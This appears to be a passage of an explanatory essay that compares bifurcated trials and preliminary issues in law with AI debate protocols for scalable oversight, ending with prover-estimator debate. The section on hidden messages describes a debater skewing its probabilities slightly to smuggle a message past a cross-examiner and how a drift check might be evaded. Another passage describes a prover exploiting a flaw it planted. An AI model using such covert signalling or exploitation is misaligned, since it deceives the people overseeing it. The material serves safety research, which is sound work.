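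## Split trials in Chicago and the problem of separate findings

If a case survives summary judgment, the court can still split the trial, hearing and deciding one issue before it hears the others. Lawyers call this bifurcation. In the wet shop floor case, the jury might first decide only whether the shop is liable. If it finds for the shop, the customer's doctors don't have to testify and nobody has to calculate the lost wages.

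Recursion in AI debate narrows a dispute further than a split trial does. When a claimant wins the first issue in a split trial, the court still tries the remaining ones, but a debate usually ends once the judge decides a single subclaim, whichever way the decision goes. Split trials provide evidence on how much time a judge can save by hearing one issue alone, and on whether hearing it alone changes the answer.

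### Local Rule 21

Federal judges in the United States have had express power to split trials since 1938, but for twenty years they rarely used it in ordinary cases. In 1959 the federal court in Chicago adopted Local Rule 21 to reduce its backlog. The rule, reprinted in *Bifurcation Unbound* (Gensler, 2000), encouraged judges to try liability before damages in injury cases but left the decision to each judge. If the jury found the defendant liable, the judge could pause for settlement talks or go straight to damages, with the same jury or a new one.

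The expected saving is the share of trials that end after the first stage, multiplied by the share of trial time those trials avoid. Judge Julius Miner, who proposed the rule, expected 40% of trials to end in a verdict for the defendant and thought evidence on damages took 70 to 80% of trial time. Hans Zeisel, of the University of Chicago, and Thomas Callahan later measured the results.

| | Trials ending after the first stage | Share of trial time spent on damages | Saving |
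|---|---|---|---|
| Miner's forecast | 40% | 70–80% | 28–32% |
| Zeisel and Callahan's study | About half | About 40% | About 20% |

Miner greatly overestimated how long it takes to try damages. He also underestimated how many trials would end early, because he counted only defence verdicts. Two-thirds of the plaintiffs who won on liability settled before the damages stage.

The formula assumes that the second stage repeats nothing from the first. Chicago's figures gave no sign of repetition, since split trials that went through both stages averaged 4.0 days and single trials averaged 4.7. But judges chose which trials to split, and may have chosen the simpler ones. Zeisel and Callahan used the judges who avoided split trials as a comparison group and concluded that this choice had not distorted their estimate much.

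The results from state courts in the same area are less favourable. Between 1959 and 1979, the parties agreed to split 979 trials in a sample of about 13,000 from Cook County, which includes Chicago. The average trial took 6.3 days, a trial of liability alone took 3.8, and a trial of damages alone took 3.3. Nobody recorded how long cases needing both stages took, but Gensler adds the two figures to get 7.1 days, which is longer than a single trial. On that estimate, splitting saves time only if more than about 23% of cases end after the first stage. The saving is 9% if 40% end there and 19% if 60% do.

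Routine splitting never spread through the federal courts. In 1966 the committee that drafts their rules wrote that judges should not split trials routinely, and many judges have since treated this as a presumption against splitting. Of the federal judges polled in 1987, 94% had split at least one trial, and 84% of those thought splitting had helped, but fewer than half had done it more than five times in three years. Chicago's rule ended in 1995.

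### Which issue to try first

Chicago's rule put liability first, but a court can start with any issue that might end the case. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews the mathematics of choosing such an order, a choice an engineer also faces when testing a machine that fails if any one part is faulty.

Suppose the customer must prove two issues, and the answers are independent of each other. Let c1 and c2 be the costs of trying them, and q1 and q2 their chances of ending the case.

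- Trying issue 1 first costs c1 + (1 − q1) × c2 on average, because the court hears issue 2 only if issue 1 doesn't end the case.
- Trying issue 2 first costs c2 + (1 − q2) × c1.

Both expressions contain c1 + c2. The first subtracts q1 × c2 and the second subtracts q2 × c1, so starting with issue 1 costs less when q1 × c2 is larger than q2 × c1. Dividing both sides by q1 × q2 shows that it costs less to start with the issue whose cost divided by its chance of ending the case is lower.

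| Issue | Days to try | Chance of ending the case | Days divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 4 | 40% | 10 |
| Causation | 1 | 25% | 4 |

Trying both issues together takes five days. Starting with breach takes 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 days on average, and starting with causation takes 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4 days. Causation should go first even though breach is more likely to end the case, because causation takes one day to try and breach takes four. The same rule puts any number of independent issues in the best order if the claimant must win all of them. If the claimant needs to win only one, as with alternative claims, the court should divide each issue's trial time by the claimant's chance of winning it.

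A debate judge could use the rule to order the forty complaints about a program. The critic would estimate how long each complaint takes to check and how likely it is to prove the program unsafe. The judge would then rank a complaint about line 212 that takes two minutes and has a 90% chance of proving the program unsafe well ahead of one about naming that takes one minute and has a 1% chance. The critic might inflate those chances to get the judge's attention, but a proper scoring rule like OpenAI's would discourage that.

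The rule can't help with an obfuscated argument. Suppose one of the three hundred estimates behind the bridge design is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one and takes equally long to check. Then the order of checking doesn't matter, and the judge would check about 150 estimates on average before finding the error.

### When the issues share evidence

The calculation changes if the same evidence bears on both issues. Suppose the court needs an eyewitness and a video to decide causation, and that evidence takes up one of the four days on breach. Trying causation alone now takes two days, while trying both issues together still takes five.

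| Order | The court remembers the shared day | A new jury has to hear it again |
|---|---|---|
| Causation first | 2 + 0.75 × 3 = 4.25 days | 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 days |
| Breach first | 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 days | 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2 days |
| Everything together | 5 days | 5 days |

With a new jury, one day of overlap removes the benefit of splitting the trial. The ordering rule still correctly puts causation before breach, but it doesn't show that a single trial would be just as good.

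*Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (Harris, Nagarajan and Tan, 2025) gives an extreme example. There are 100 tests that cost 1 each if done separately, while any group of them done together costs at most 10. The first has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a fault, the next 1 in 8, and so on. A tester who always picks the test or group with the lowest ratio of cost to chance of finding a fault will do them one at a time. There is at least an even chance that nothing is wrong, in which case the tester does all 100 tests separately at a cost of 100, so the average cost is at least 50. Doing them all at once costs 10.

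Shared evidence can also link the answers. A jury that believes the eyewitness about the fall will probably believe the same person about the puddle. This can change the best order when there are three or more issues, but not when there are two, because the court always hears the second in full if the first doesn't end the case. Suppose issues A, B and C take a day each and have a 40%, 35% and 30% chance of ending the case, but B can end it only if A would too. If A doesn't end the case, B can't either, so C should come next. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order when the answers depend on each other is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every large set of issues.

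American courts often say they won't split a trial if the issues share any evidence. Schwartz (1967) pointed out in *Severance* that they don't follow this rule, since almost any hearing on damages has to go over some of the facts about liability. Schwartz thought the court should ask whether the likely saving outweighs the likely repetition. The saving is larger if the judge splits the case early and suspends preparation on everything else. A judge who waits until the trial to split it saves courtroom time, but by then both sides have paid to prepare every issue.

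Overlap should matter less in AI debate, because the same judge can consider a second subclaim with the first exchange still available, and rereading it takes a model very little time. But if a human judge has only ten minutes, two subclaims that need the same long explanation should probably be debated together.

### Cheaper trials can bring more of them

Landes (1993), in *Sequential Versus Unitary Trials*, argued that splitting a trial lowers the expected cost of each case for both sides, which encourages more people to sue and makes settlement less likely. The total cost of litigation may therefore rise.

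Suppose the customer would receive $100,000 for winning, and each side would spend $20,000 on liability and $20,000 on damages. A customer with a 35% chance of proving liability expects to receive $35,000 from a single trial that costs $40,000, so suing isn't worthwhile. In a split trial, the customer spends the $20,000 on damages only after proving liability, so the expected cost falls to $27,000 and the lawsuit becomes worth bringing.

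Splitting the trial also narrows the range for settlement. If both sides give the customer a 50% chance of winning, the customer should accept anything above $10,000 to avoid a single trial, and the shop should pay up to $90,000. If they expect a split trial, the limits are $20,000 and $80,000. De Mot shows in *Sequential Trials and the English Rule* that when the loser pays both sides' costs, only the claimant expects to save by splitting, because a defendant who wins the first issue wouldn't have paid for the second anyway.

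However, splitting a trial may also make it easier for the parties to agree, because the first stage can reveal facts that one party had kept private. *Sequential versus Unitary Trials with Asymmetric Information* (Chen, Chien and Chu, 1997) models how this information can come out.

Landes's effect didn't appear in Chicago. In the two years before Local Rule 21, 217 of 1,435 injury cases reached trial, and in the two years after it, 216 of 1,433 did. But a small drop in the share of cases ending before trial, from 84.9% to about 81%, would have increased the number of trials by 25%. That is enough to cancel the time saved if each trial is 20% shorter.

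A developer decides how many AI debates to run, so making debates cheaper increases their number only if the developer wants more. Debaters, however, choose how many disputes to raise. If a debater loses less from a failed dispute because the judge can resolve it quickly, the debater has reason to raise weaker ones. Any charge for raising a dispute should therefore not fall just because hearings become shorter.

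### Who wins a split trial

Early figures suggested that splitting trials greatly helped defendants. According to Gensler, the procedure scholar Charles Alan Wright cited a study in which defendants won 79% of verdicts in split trials and 42% in single ones.

Those percentages probably exaggerate the difference, because they seem to come from the Chicago cases with the settlements left out. Juries there reached a verdict in 73% of single trials. Plaintiffs won 42% of all single trials and defendants won about 31%, so defendants won about 42% of the verdicts. But most plaintiffs who won on liability in a split trial then settled, so a count of final verdicts leaves out their wins. If settlements count as wins for the plaintiff, plaintiffs won 44% of split trials and 66% of single ones. That gap is still large, although judges may have split the cases in which the plaintiff looked weaker.

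Experiments avoid this problem by giving different people the same case. In 1990 Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens played a four-hour recording of an invented pollution trial, with slides, to 66 mock juries of six people. Some juries heard all the evidence before deciding anything, and others heard and decided one issue at a time. The table shows how often the juries found for the plaintiffs.

| | Single trial | Split trial |
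|---|---|---|
| The verdict | 100% | 74.3% |
| Whether the chemicals could cause such illnesses | 85.4% | 68.6% |
| The same question, when it was the only one the jury had to answer | 87.5% | 25% |

The last row is the closest to a debate decided on one subclaim. Both groups answered the same single question, but the single-trial juries had also heard about the company's conduct and the plaintiffs' injuries. The percentages in that row match seven out of eight juries and two out of eight, so the groups were probably very small and the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

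Stephan Landsman and colleagues tested a different split in 1998. Their participants watched a recorded trial based on an asbestos case. About half decided all the issues at once, and the rest decided whether the company had to compensate the plaintiff before hearing about punitive damages (extra money meant to punish the company). The company lost in 42.8% of split trials and 55.2% of single ones. The form of the trial mattered more than the strength of the evidence. Plaintiffs with a weak case won about 48% of the time in a single trial, while plaintiffs with a stronger case won 45% in a split one.

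However, this effect appeared among people who decided alone. Groups that deliberated as juries reached much the same results under both procedures, except that they more often failed to agree in single trials. Most AI debates have only one judge, so the result for individuals is more relevant, but the jury result suggests that discussion between several judges might reduce the effect.

Although split trials helped defendants in other respects, those found liable fared worse. In the pollution experiment, plaintiffs who won received $429,000 on average after a split trial and $274,000 after a single one. Even if only 62.5% of plaintiffs win after a split, as happened when juries heard and decided liability alone, the average over all plaintiffs is about $268,000, almost the same as after a single trial. In the asbestos experiment, juries that found the company liable added punitive damages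 92% of the time after a split trial and 75% of the time after a single one.

White (2002), in *Explaining the Flood of Asbestos Litigation*, studied real asbestos trials between 1987 and 2002 and found that splitting them nearly tripled the amount a plaintiff could expect. The judges used the pause between stages to press for settlements, sometimes including thousands of other claims. In Mississippi, one jury awarded 12 plaintiffs $48 million in the first stage. The companies settled after the judge threatened to let the same jury consider punitive damages, and they later settled the other 1,738 claims in the group. White argues that results like these encouraged lawyers to file more claims.

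De Mot, Luppi and Parisi (2015), in *Are Sequential Trials Really Better than Unitary Trials?*, suggest why splitting might favour defendants even if juries behave the same way. In their model, each side can improve its chances by spending more. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, the second issue is evenly balanced, and each side would spend $12,500 on it. Reaching the second stage is worth $37,500 to the plaintiff (half of $100,000, less the spending) but costs the defendant $62,500. The defendant therefore spends about 1.7 times as much as the plaintiff on the first issue. If that issue would otherwise be evenly balanced, and extra spending has the same moderate effect on both issues, the plaintiff's chance of winning it falls from 50% to about 44%.

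This effect depends on the cost of the second stage, so it should mostly disappear in a debate where both sides have the same word limit and lose nothing by continuing. It could return if a debater has to give up points to keep a dispute going, as in OpenAI's protocol.

### Less sympathy, or lost context

People who favour split trials say that they keep sympathy out of the decision about fault. A juror who has seen the plaintiff's injuries may find the defendant at fault because they want to help the plaintiff. In an experiment by Brian Bornstein, mock jurors considered a woman's claim that birth control pills had given her ovarian cancer. Half learned that she had a good chance of recovery, and the other half that she would probably die. Both groups had the same evidence about the drug company, but the second group was almost twice as likely to find for her.

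Critics say splitting removes context the jury needs. Cytryn, a trial lawyer who argues against the practice in *Bifurcation in Personal Injury Cases* (2001), compares it to "telling a joke without a punch line". Jurors who don't know that anyone was badly hurt may not take the question seriously. Sometimes the missing evidence also bears directly on the issue they are deciding. In a Florida case about a fall on a ship, the plaintiff's testimony was confused and inconsistent because of a brain injury. The jury that decided liability needed the medical evidence to understand why, and the court ordered a new trial.

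Both explanations have some support. Bornstein found that a worse injury always increased sympathy, but it led to more findings of liability only when the jurors could award the woman money. This favours the sympathy explanation, because an injury that simply made jurors pay closer attention should have had the same effect either way. But Bordens and Horowitz listened to their juries' discussions and found that those who had to decide causation separately often relied on stereotypes, such as a big company against the little guy. The juries in single trials drew on all the evidence to answer each question, including evidence irrelevant to it.

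Gensler concludes that neither group handled causation well and that splitting a trial merely exposes a jury's failure to understand the issue. That seems right about the pollution trial, where jurors had little everyday experience to draw on. But it doesn't account for the Florida case, where the jury would have judged the testimony better if it had known more.

Supporters also expect jurors to better understand a shorter, more focused trial. Landsman's participants remembered the testimony no better when the trial was split, but the recording contained less than three hours of evidence, so this result is weak evidence about long trials.

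A debate judge who sees only one subclaim faces the same trade-off. Without the rest of the argument, the judge can't favour the side whose overall answer sounds nicer, and is less likely to be anchored by the opening statements. But the judge may not know how precise the answer has to be. "The cable can carry 40 tonnes" may be close enough to the truth if the bridge needs it to carry 20, but dangerously wrong if the bridge needs 39.

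Developers could test this by giving three groups of judges the same subclaim, whose answer the developers already know. The first group would see only the subclaim, the second would also see a neutral sentence about why it matters, and the third would see the entire debate. If the second group does best, the judges needed context but not advocacy. The test should include subclaims whose true answer supports the less attractive conclusion, because they would show whether the rest of the debate biases the judge.

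### "Treacherous short cuts"

English judges can also order a separate trial of any issue. They often use this power for a preliminary issue, typically a question of law that the court answers before it finds out what happened. If the law is against the claimant even on the claimant's own version of events, the court doesn't need to hear witnesses.

*Tilling v Whiteman* (1979) shows how this can go wrong. Two women jointly owned a house and had let it to a tenant. The law let owners recover a former home if they needed to live there again, but only one of the two wanted to. The county court judge ruled, as a preliminary point, that this wasn't enough. After two appeals, the House of Lords decided that it was, and the case had to return to the county court, which still hadn't found the facts. Lord Scarman warned that preliminary points of law are too often "treacherous short cuts", which can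 end in delay, anxiety and expense. Lord Wilberforce thought courts should normally confine them to cases with complicated facts and a short, easy question of law.

Later judges turned these warnings into tests. In *McLoughlin v Jones* (2001), the Court of Appeal gave four conditions for a preliminary issue:

1. The issue should be decisive, or at least potentially decisive.
2. If it is a question of law, the court should decide it on facts that the parties agree or that the court assumes.
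3. The court should be able to try it without much delay, allowing for a possible appeal.
4. The court should make the order itself, after a case management conference.

In *Steele v Steele*, from the same year, the judge also asked whether the effort of agreeing the facts would use up the saving, whether the answer might turn out to be irrelevant, and whether the losing party could amend its case to avoid the result.

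The last question also applies to a debate. Suppose the judge decides that one estimate in the bridge design is wrong, and the debater replies that a different calculation gives the same strength without it. If the rules allow this, the hearing hasn't settled anything about the bridge's strength. If they don't, a debater with a sound conclusion can lose because of one badly chosen step, as nearly happened to the honest side in OpenAI's physics debates. A reasonable compromise is to ask both debaters beforehand what they will concede if they lose the subclaim, and to have the judge hear a different subclaim if the answer is "nothing".

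Relying on assumed facts can also waste the judge's time. A judge might spend ten minutes deciding whether a cable would hold in a 150 km/h wind before the debaters establish that the bridge stands in a sheltered valley. If a factual assumption takes little effort to check, it is better to settle it first. This also follows from the ordering rule when checking the assumption has a fair chance of ending the dispute.

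### Likely steps and an unlikely conclusion

Deciding issues separately can produce the wrong result even if each decision is reasonable. Suppose the customer has shown a 60% chance that the shop was careless and a 60% chance that carelessness caused the fall. Each element is more likely true than not, so under the usual instructions the customer wins. But if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The court therefore orders the shop to pay even though the shop probably shouldn't have to.

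Lawyers call this the conjunction problem. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen discussed it in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) as a reason to doubt that legal proof works like ordinary probability. Alternative claims have the opposite problem. A customer with two independent grounds for suing, each 40% likely to be sound, loses on both, although there is a 64% chance that at least one is sound.

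One reply is that elements are rarely independent. The same witness may support both breach and causation, and the chance that both are true could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, the higher figure applying if they are always true or false together. Another reply is that jurors don't multiply probabilities but ask which side's whole story is more convincing. That describes some juries well, but a split trial makes it harder for jurors to compare whole stories, because once the first jury has found that the shop was careless, the second must treat that as certain even if the evidence made it only 60% likely.

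The problem grows with the number of steps. If an argument has thirty independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 74%. With 69 steps, it drops just below 50%. As with obfuscated arguments, a debate judge who decides any one of these steps will rightly find it almost certainly true. That finding shows little about the whole argument unless the critic knew where the error was.

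Debaters could reduce the problem by stating a probability for the conclusion as well as for each step, and letting the opponent dispute how they combined them. A program can check part of this. If each of thirty steps is 99% likely to be correct, the probability that all of them are correct is between 70% and 99%, however the steps are related. It can't be lower than 70% because the chances of error add up to at most 30%. A debater who claims 95% for the conclusion would have to explain why errors in the steps mostly occur together, and the judge could hear that explanation instead of one of the thirty steps.

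### When majorities contradict each other

A different problem arises if several people judge the case. Suppose three court judges hear the customer's claim, and the customer must prove both breach and causation.

| | Was the shop careless? | Did that cause the fall? | Should the customer win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
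| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each judge is consistent, the majority's findings on the issues contradict its vote on the result. The customer wins if the court votes issue by issue, and the shop wins if it votes on the result. The American law professors Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager analysed this problem, which became known as the doctrinal paradox, in *Unpacking the Court* (1986) and *The One and the Many* (1993). A split trial in effect uses issue-by-issue voting, because the court has already announced its finding on carelessness when it turns to causation.

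Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each of three judges has a 70% chance of being right about each issue, independently of the others.

| What is true | Right result when they vote on each issue | Right result when they vote on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The shop was careless and this caused the fall | 61% | 49% |
| Only one of the two is true | 83% | 89% |
| Neither is true | 95% | 98% |

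Voting on the outcome is better than voting on each issue at rejecting bad claims, although some judges may reject them for the wrong reason. It is worse at recognising sound claims, because a judge who is wrong about either issue will usually vote against the customer. The better choice depends on how many claims are sound and which mistake matters more. A developer using debate to decide whether a program is safe to install would probably accept some wrong rejections to avoid approving a dangerous program, and so should prefer a vote on the outcome.

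Panels are a realistic option in AI debate. Carro and colleagues got better results by pooling three people's votes. But if a panel votes only on the subclaim that the debate has reached, most of its members might reject the conclusion without anyone noticing. The same thing can happen if developers give different subclaims to different panels to save time.

Each judge could instead answer two questions, one about the subclaim and one about the conclusion, and name the other subclaim they doubt most. If the majorities agree, the debate can end. If they conflict, the doubted subclaims show where the judges disagree, and the panel can hear arguments on one of them next. In the example above, Judge 2 would name causation and Judge 3 would name breach, so the debaters would know they have two doubts to address, each held by only one judge.

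## Prover-estimator debate: who must locate the flaw

A court judge who doubts a claim can usually say which element is in doubt. In an obfuscated argument, the problem Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020, neither debater can identify the doubtful step. Theorists have since designed two forms of debate with this problem in mind. Doubly-efficient debate requires one debater to write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. Prover-estimator debate still breaks claims recursively into subclaims but no longer requires the critic to find the flaw.

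### Writing out the whole argument

The 2018 theory of debate gave both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might have been able to win only by searching through every possible solution. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, looked for rules under which an honest debater needs only modest effort, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version:

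1. One debater writes out every step of its argument.
2. The other debater, acting as cross-examiner, points to one step it thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier steps it relies on. If the step is right, the writer wins, and if it is wrong, the cross-examiner wins.

The judge has to check only one step of an argument, even if the argument has a million. The honest debater does little more work than it would take to solve the problem without having to convince anyone. A person can check any single step, and the theory assumes that the debaters can predict how a person would judge each one, so an honest cross-examiner can go through the steps until it finds the wrong one.

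People often disagree about a step, so the full protocol works with probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn and wants to leave out studies with clear flaws. The writer says there is a 3 in 4 chance that a person would call one study flawed. The debaters then generate a random number together, so that neither controls it, and use it to decide whether the rest of the argument treats the study as flawed. If the cross-examiner objects, the debate stops and the judge asks a sample of people about that study. The writer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

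This works only if the conclusion does not depend too delicately on individual judgments. If a few people out of a thousand change their yes-or-no answers, the average hardly moves, but a single changed answer can alter whether the number of yeses is odd. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define K as the largest factor by which a small shift in people's judgments can be amplified in the conclusion. The number of judgments needed to settle one disputed step rises with the square of K. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million judgments. Constants in proofs are often much larger than practice requires, but the number of judgments can still be large even if it does not grow with the length of the argument.

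### A correct verdict with a hidden message

Even if this protocol always leads to the right verdict, a debater could convey other things along the way. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants people to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can honestly prove that the bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglect.

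In their mathematical version, the hidden message is a single yes or no. The debater raises every probability it reports by a tiny amount for yes and lowers it by the same amount for no. The cross-examiner stops the debate only when a single report is too far from the truth, so sufficiently small shifts don't stop it and hardly affect who wins. Yet the information they carry grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, so a debater who halves the shift needs about four times as many steps to convey the same amount.

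Holland and colleagues propose letting the cross-examiner also object to a persistent drift over the last W steps. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, but a constant shift does not, so the smallest shift the check can detect shrinks with the square root of W. By their figures, W must be at least 256 to catch the largest shift that their main result shows to be safe for the debater. The judge would then have to check at least 256 steps, which loses much of the advantage of checking only one.

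A debater could probably also evade the check by alternating between high and low reports in a prearranged pattern, which would keep the average near zero. Holland and colleagues say only that their remedy limits the strategy they studied. Their results are theorems about a simplified debater, and they ran no experiments with language models. Still, the concern is familiar from court, where a party can prove a point with true evidence that also prejudices the jury.

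### When the argument is too long

A model may solve a problem in a few steps that draw on everything it learned in training, but the same solution in steps a person could check would be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this brings recursion back. Suppose a model's solution has 1,000 steps, and each takes 1,000 smaller steps to justify to a person, so the full argument has a million. If the cross-examiner picks one large step and the writer expands only that one, the writer produces 2,000 steps in total.

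But if neither debater knows whether the large steps are right, the cross-examiner can't tell which to pick, and the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. One idea in the post is to let the cross-examiner test the writer with a similar subproblem whose answer it already knows. For instance, if the writer claims that a huge number has no prime factors in some range, the cross-examiner could multiply two large primes and ask the same question about the product. A writer who can't answer probably had no good basis for the original claim. This test works for some kinds of subproblem but not others.

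### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover has to say which of these probabilities is wrong and in which direction, while the estimator never has to point to an error.

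The debate begins with the prover answering yes or no. The estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes, and a random draw picks yes with that probability. The prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then deals with one claim, for which the estimator has already given a probability p:

1. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right.
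2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule determines whether the claim is true from the answers to the subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the answer to one depends on the answers to others.
4. A random draw makes each subclaim true or false according to those probabilities. The rule turns the result into a verdict on the claim, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
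5. If the prover said "too low", it receives the round's stake multiplied by (verdict − p). If it said "too high", it receives the stake multiplied by (p − verdict). If it said "about right", it receives nothing. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.
6. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's direct decision on the claim replaces the random verdict. A copy of the prover that has not seen the debate supplies the facts the judge needs, so the prover can't adapt its story to the branch in dispute. OpenAI's cross-examination rule used the same device.

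The fifth step tests whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the estimator says a bridge is 90% likely to be strong enough, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply only 40%. A prover that said "too high" gains half the stake on average. A court that decides issues separately has no such check, so the conjunction problem can arise.

### One false subclaim in ten

Suppose the prover claims that a bridge design is strong enough because ten estimates are all correct. A test on a scale model has shown the design is too weak. Exactly one estimate is wrong, and neither debater knows which. In a classic recursive debate, the critic has to pick one, with a 1 in 10 chance of finding the error.

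In prover-estimator debate, the estimator gives the design a 0% chance of being strong enough and each of the ten estimates a 90% chance of being correct. It adds that exactly one estimate is wrong, so if the first nine are correct, the tenth must be wrong. Without that addition, the 0% would conflict with the other probabilities, because ten independent estimates that are each 90% likely to be correct will all be correct about 35% of the time.

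The prover must now pick an estimate and say whether 90% is too low or too high. The table shows what the prover gains if it picks at random, the judge then rules on that estimate, and the stake is 1.

| The estimate is | Chance | Gain from "too low" | Gain from "too high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | 10% | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 |

The prover gains nothing on average, whatever it says. Splitting the chosen estimate into ten claims doesn't help, because the estimator can give each a 99% chance and the average gain is again zero. The prover also misses the starting reward it would have earned by admitting that the design was too weak.

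The result changes if the prover knows which estimate is wrong and the estimator doesn't. The prover can then pick that estimate, say "too high", and gain 0.9, benefiting from a flaw it planted. When a reader raised this possibility, Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and skills, as two copies of one model would. Developers could also let the estimator see the prover's reasoning. The guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger model.

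### How far a small error can spread

An honest prover needs protection from an estimator that makes the same excuse about a sound argument. If all ten estimates are correct, the estimator can still claim that one of them is wrong. Each of its probabilities is then off by only 10 percentage points, but its conclusion is off by 100.

Stability measures how much small errors in the probabilities of subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's probability by at most a small amount ε from its correct value never changes the conclusion's probability by more than ρ × ε. A low ρ means the argument is robust to these errors.

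Suppose eight studies all find that a drug works, and that this conclusion holds if one study is wrong but fails if two or more are. If each study has a probability ε of being wrong, the average number of wrong studies is 8ε. Since each failure requires at least two wrong studies, the probability that the conclusion fails is at most 8ε/2, or 4ε. This argument therefore has ρ = 4.

The errors can reach that limit. Suppose four laboratories each ran two of the studies, an error at a laboratory ruins both of its studies, and at most one laboratory makes an error. If ε is 5%, the conclusion fails 20% of the time. If the eight studies went wrong independently, the conclusion would fail less than 6% of the time. But ρ has to cover the worst case, because the estimator can choose which errors it says occur together.

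The same reasoning covers any argument whose subclaims are all true and whose conclusion fails once m of the q subclaims are false. The average number of false subclaims is at most qε, and each failure needs at least m of them, so ρ = q/m. Two cases matter most:

- If the conclusion rests on one decisive subclaim, it is true exactly when that subclaim is true. Changing the subclaim's probability by ε changes the conclusion's by ε, so ρ = 1.
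- If the conclusion needs all q subclaims, one false subclaim is enough to defeat it. Then m = 1 and ρ = q. The errors reach this limit when no two subclaims are ever false together.

Such an argument cannot have a value below 1, because the estimator can assign probability ε to all the subclaims being false together.

In a lawsuit, ρ can be much higher for one side than the other. A customer who deserves to win a negligence claim must prove all four elements, so the argument for the customer has ρ = 4. If the shop deserves to win because it took reasonable care, the result depends only on that finding, so the argument for the shop has ρ = 1.

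The stakes in the debate grow by a factor of ρ each round to offset the estimator's ability to spread its error across subclaims. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator gives a true claim a 60% chance, which is 0.4 too low. To look consistent, it must be off by at least 0.1 on some subclaim, and the prover picks that one. In the next round, it must be off by at least 0.025. The stake is then 16 times as large, and 16 × 0.025 is 0.4, so spreading the error has not reduced the estimator's penalty. If it tries to correct its error earlier, its probabilities conflict and it is penalized in that round.

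The first preprint, in June 2025, had a stricter condition that required errors to shrink. In the example Brown-Cohen and Irving gave at the time, an estimator that assigned each subclaim a 90% probability should assign the main claim 95%. The July 2026 version acknowledges and corrects an error in the preprint's main theorem. In the corrected proof, errors may grow by a factor of ρ, and the stakes grow with them.

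### Two guarantees and their price

The theorem has two parts. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and set the stake in the last round to 1.

Completeness means that if an honest prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, its average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.

Soundness limits the dishonest prover's reward. For every prover, some estimator holds the prover's average reward to at most a/ρ^(d+1) + η, where a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that a larger estimator can reduce. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable and nobody can answer the subclaims.

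A prover that is always right therefore earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while one that is right 90% of the time earns at most 0.9/ρ^(d+1) + η. The first prover earns more as long as η is less than 0.1/ρ^(d+1). The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, so a false answer to a particular question may still go unpenalized.

The drawback is that the proof requires a large estimator, with size proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims and n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. It is so large because the estimator in the proof handles all 2^q combinations of answers to the subclaims. A trained model might well work at a far smaller size. But the formula is a reason to split each claim into only a few subclaims, which requires more rounds and so reduces the honest prover's reward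 whenever ρ is above 1.

The next table gives that reward for arguments that split three times into eight subclaims, ending in 512 claims small enough to judge.

| What the conclusion needs at each split | ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive subclaim | 1 | 1 |
| At least seven of the eight | 4 | 1/256 |
| All eight | 8 | 1/4,096 |

For comparison, a critic who chose branches at random would find a single false claim among the 512 once in 512 debates, on average. So prover-estimator debate can give a stronger training signal than random checking when an argument can contain some errors and still hold, but not when every step must be correct.

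The proof also doesn't provide a way to build the estimator. Its algorithm starts with arbitrary probabilities, looks for a way for the prover to profit by telling them apart from the truth, and corrects them, repeating this until no such way earns more than a tiny amount. The final estimator resembles a good weather forecaster. If it rains on 90 of the 100 days for which the forecast was 90%, nobody without better information can make money by betting against the forecasts. Every correction uses the right answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their algorithm "cannot be run". The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but training would still have to find it.

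### The burden falls on the prover

When neither side can find the flaw, the estimator's probabilities stand and the prover loses, like a claimant who bears the burden of persuasion and leaves the court undecided. The estimator can express doubt without locating the error, somewhat as Celotex could point to a gap in the widow's evidence.

Prover-estimator debate penalizes unjustified doubt to stop a critic from defeating every long honest argument this way. The estimator incurs a penalty whenever the prover shows that one of the estimator's probabilities was too low, whereas a defendant who makes a customer prove an obvious fact often faces no penalty.

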